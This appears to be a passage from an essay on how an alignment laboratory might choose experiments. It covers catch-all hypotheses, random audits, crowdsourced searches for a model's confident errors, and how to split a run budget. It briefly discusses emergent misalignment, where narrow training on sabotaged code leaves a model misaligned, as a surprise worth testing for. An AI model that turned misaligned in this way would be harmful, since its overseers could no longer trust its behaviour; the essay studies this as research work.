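For C, the mean forecast is now 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, which has an entropy of 0.358 bits. The mean entropy of the forecasts is 0.227 bits, so C scores 0.131 bits and now ranks above D. If C costs a quarter as much as B, it also provides more information for the money than B, at 0.524 bits for the same price. A still scores zero because the catch-all makes the same forecast as the other predictors.

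If C comes out yes, the catch-all's weight rises from 10% to 74%. The experimenter should then stop ranking experiments and look for a new explanation, because the catch-all can't be used to predict what will happen next. Suppose a researcher proposes that the training changed the assistant's whole character, and estimates that this would have given C a 0.6 chance of a yes. If the new hypothesis is given half of the catch-all's original 10%, repeating the calculation puts the new hypothesis at 41%, the catch-all at 34%, and the four predictors together at 25%. But the researcher already knew the result when choosing 0.6, so the new hypothesis needs a fresh test.

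If the result of C is no, the catch-all's weight falls to 5.4%. Another experiment like C would then have an expected gain of only 0.081 bits, and B would be the better choice even at four times the price. The catch-all therefore justifies running an experiment like C occasionally, but not a long series of them.

The catch-all's weight can fall too far. Five uneventful results would reduce it from 10% to 0.4%, even if all five came from experiments that researchers already understood well. A correct theory that nobody has thought of would probably have predicted those results too. It would be safer to give each kind of experiment its own catch-all, so that routine results about coding don't lower the weight given to surprises about deception.

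The catch-all is also poor at choosing which agreed forecast to test. An experiment for which all four predictors forecast 0.001 scores 0.180 bits, more than C, although the predictors may be so sure because the answer is obvious. A laboratory that relied on a simple catch-all would therefore test obvious claims. The experimenter still has to choose among the agreed experiments at random or by judging which forecasts matter.

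### How much weight should "something else" get?

The calculation depends heavily on two numbers that the experimenter has to make up. The next table shows how they affect C.

| Catch-all's weight | Its forecast of yes | Expected gain from C (bits) | Catch-all's weight after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.131 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.320 | 83% |
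| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.245 | 91% |

Philosophers and statisticians have long argued about whether such numbers are meaningful. Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calls the catch-all's forecasts "totally intractable". The catch-all includes every theory people will think of in the future, so working out what it predicts would mean guessing the future history of science. He recommends comparing only the listed theories, because the catch-all then drops out of the calculation.

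That works for choosing between two known theories, but it gives no reason to run C, since neither result would change the four predictors' relative odds.

One of Salmon's own examples shows why leaving out the catch-all can be a mistake. In the early nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about whether light consisted of waves or particles. David Brewster found dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases, and neither theory could explain them. Physicists could explain the lines only after they had developed a new physics of atoms. Salmon says that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong.

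Kyle Stanford argues that this kind of situation is typical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, he points to a long record of scientists failing to think of theories that their evidence supported equally well. Mechanics went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and beyond, and the evidence at each stage also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. He accepts that history is fallible evidence for this, and several philosophers have criticised the argument.

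This problem matters for any method that works by elimination. According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, ruling out all but one of the available theories doesn't justify believing the last one if there is reason to think plausible alternatives are missing. Alignment research is young and has already had at least one large surprise, so giving missing alternatives a weight near zero seems hard to defend. But Stanford's examples are fundamental theories replaced over centuries, so a laboratory can't use them to decide whether the right weight for next month's training run is 2% or 20%.

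G. A. Barnard and other statisticians debated a similar problem. In the part that *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces, one speaker says that adding "something else" to the list is workable if you can honestly consider it improbable. In another excerpt, a speaker objects that any probability depends on which alternatives somebody happened to think of. Two people may each conclude that a coin has a one-third chance of being fair, but if they considered different alternatives, they have no reason to act alike. Likewise, a committee's 2% estimate of misalignment risk means something different if it considered four explanations than if it considered forty.

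In 1970, Abner Shimony advised against assigning the catch-all a numerical probability. He was more concerned with making room for specific new ideas. In *Vindication*, he defends the rule that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability that the evidence could lead people to accept it. He admits that a precise definition of "seriously proposed" would be arbitrary and that a vague one leaves a lot to personal judgement. He prefers a broad reading that doesn't depend on the proposer's credentials. A laboratory could follow this by admitting any hypothesis whose supporter is willing to forecast the results of particular experiments.

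Shimony also warns against too much doubt. Two investigators can agree that an experiment is free of bias and still be wrong, but research would stop if unspecified suspicions could undermine every check. Giving a catch-all hypothesis a weight of 0.9 would have much the same effect, because hardly any result could establish a listed hypothesis.

Random audits can partly solve this problem, because they can test the made-up numbers. With a weight of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.5, the catch-all raises the overall chance of a yes on C from 2% to 6.8%. If 6.8% is about right for experiments like C in general, there is less than a 2% chance that 59 audits would all give a no. A laboratory that saw 59 noes should lower the weight or the forecast, and one that saw ten yeses should raise them. Until it has such a record, a laboratory should check whether its choice of experiment stays the same across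 a range of weights.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

A laboratory can ask people to look for errors instead of waiting to find them by chance. Attenberg and colleagues tried this with programs that detected hate speech and adult content on web pages.

They recruited workers online to submit pages that a program would misclassify, and trusted judges checked the submissions. The first version paid up to 50 cents per error, but workers had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether a page had succeeded. The team then changed the system to show workers the program's answer immediately. Workers began submitting harmless pages that the program had flagged as hateful, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong.

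The final version separated the two kinds of error and paid more for mistakes the program had made with greater confidence. For hate speech, the program had misclassified 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly across its confidence levels. For adult content, it had misclassified over 25% of the submitted pages and 16% of the random sample. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

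The errors also followed patterns, since a new model trained on some of them could classify others. But that model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those did poorly on the workers' errors. The two methods seem to find different kinds of mistake, which is a reason to use both.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the workers did, because it counts errors per submitted page and ignores the pages they looked at and rejected. Their 27% also doesn't measure how often the program is wrong in general, which requires a random sample.

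Later projects have given searchers more guidance. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, Vandenhof (2019) derives simple rules that describe a model's confident predictions, then challenges people to find cases that contradict the rules. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes an open challenge to find images that models confidently misclassify.

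Vandenhof's approach would suit alignment experiments well. An experimenter could summarise the committee's agreed forecasts in a rule, such as "training on a narrow coding task changes only how a model writes code", and invite people to look for counterexamples. In 2024, someone given that rule might have thought of training a model on sabotaged code, though this is easy to say with hindsight.

But checking a submission would be much more expensive. Anyone can recognise a hateful page by reading it, but to find out whether a training run misaligns a model, you have to do the run. The laboratory would therefore have to choose a few proposals to test, based on their reasoning. Searchers could try their ideas on small models first, but emergent misalignment is much weaker in those, so some of the best ideas would appear to fail.

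If the laboratory pays for any result to which the committee gave a 2% chance, people can submit many such experiments and wait for a fluke. Paying only when a repeat run gives the same result would reduce the chance of paying for a fluke to 0.04% per experiment. The laboratory should also specify which failures it cares about, or it will mostly receive submissions that exploit loopholes in the wording of its questions. AI agents could search more cheaply than people, but they may have the same blind spots as a committee of language models.

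### Dividing the budget

Nobody appears to have tested how a laboratory should divide its runs among these methods. The split below is a reasoned starting point for a programme that can afford 50 runs of similar cost at a time.

| Use | First 50 runs | Next 50, if audits find two or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed experiments | 35 | 20 |
| Random audits | 10 | 15 |
| Open-ended exploration | 5 | 15 |

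Disputed experiments get the most runs at first because they are the most likely to distinguish between the laboratory's existing hypotheses. Half of the audits could cover forecasts that safety decisions depend on, and the other half could cover the rest of the list. Exploration includes running searchers' proposals and following up strange results without a forecast, which is how researchers found emergent misalignment.

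The experimenter should set the rule for changing the split before seeing any results. If the ten audits find no errors that a repeat run confirms, the split can stay as it is. After several clean rounds, the laboratory could halve the number of audits, but it shouldn't stop them, because new models and new kinds of experiment can introduce new shared errors. If the audits find one error, the next few should cover similar experiments, since Attenberg and colleagues' results suggest that confident mistakes cluster.

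Two or more errors trigger the larger shift in the table. The chance of that is about 9% if 5% of the agreed forecasts are wrong, and about 62% if 20% are. The rule will therefore miss many serious problems in the first round, and it will sometimes trigger the larger shift when few forecasts are wrong. An unnecessary shift means giving up 15 disputed experiments, which seems acceptable when the alternative is to keep relying on predictors that are often wrong together. More cautious updating, as in the maximin method of Abdulsamad and colleagues, would make those predictors less confident but wouldn't supply the missing explanation.

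The extra exploration is meant to produce that explanation. Once somebody proposes one, the experimenter can add it to the committee, include its forecasts, and return to the first split with a new set of audits. After the insecure-code result, for example, researchers had *content* and *intent* to compare, and they could have used the disagreement score to choose the experiment that separated them.
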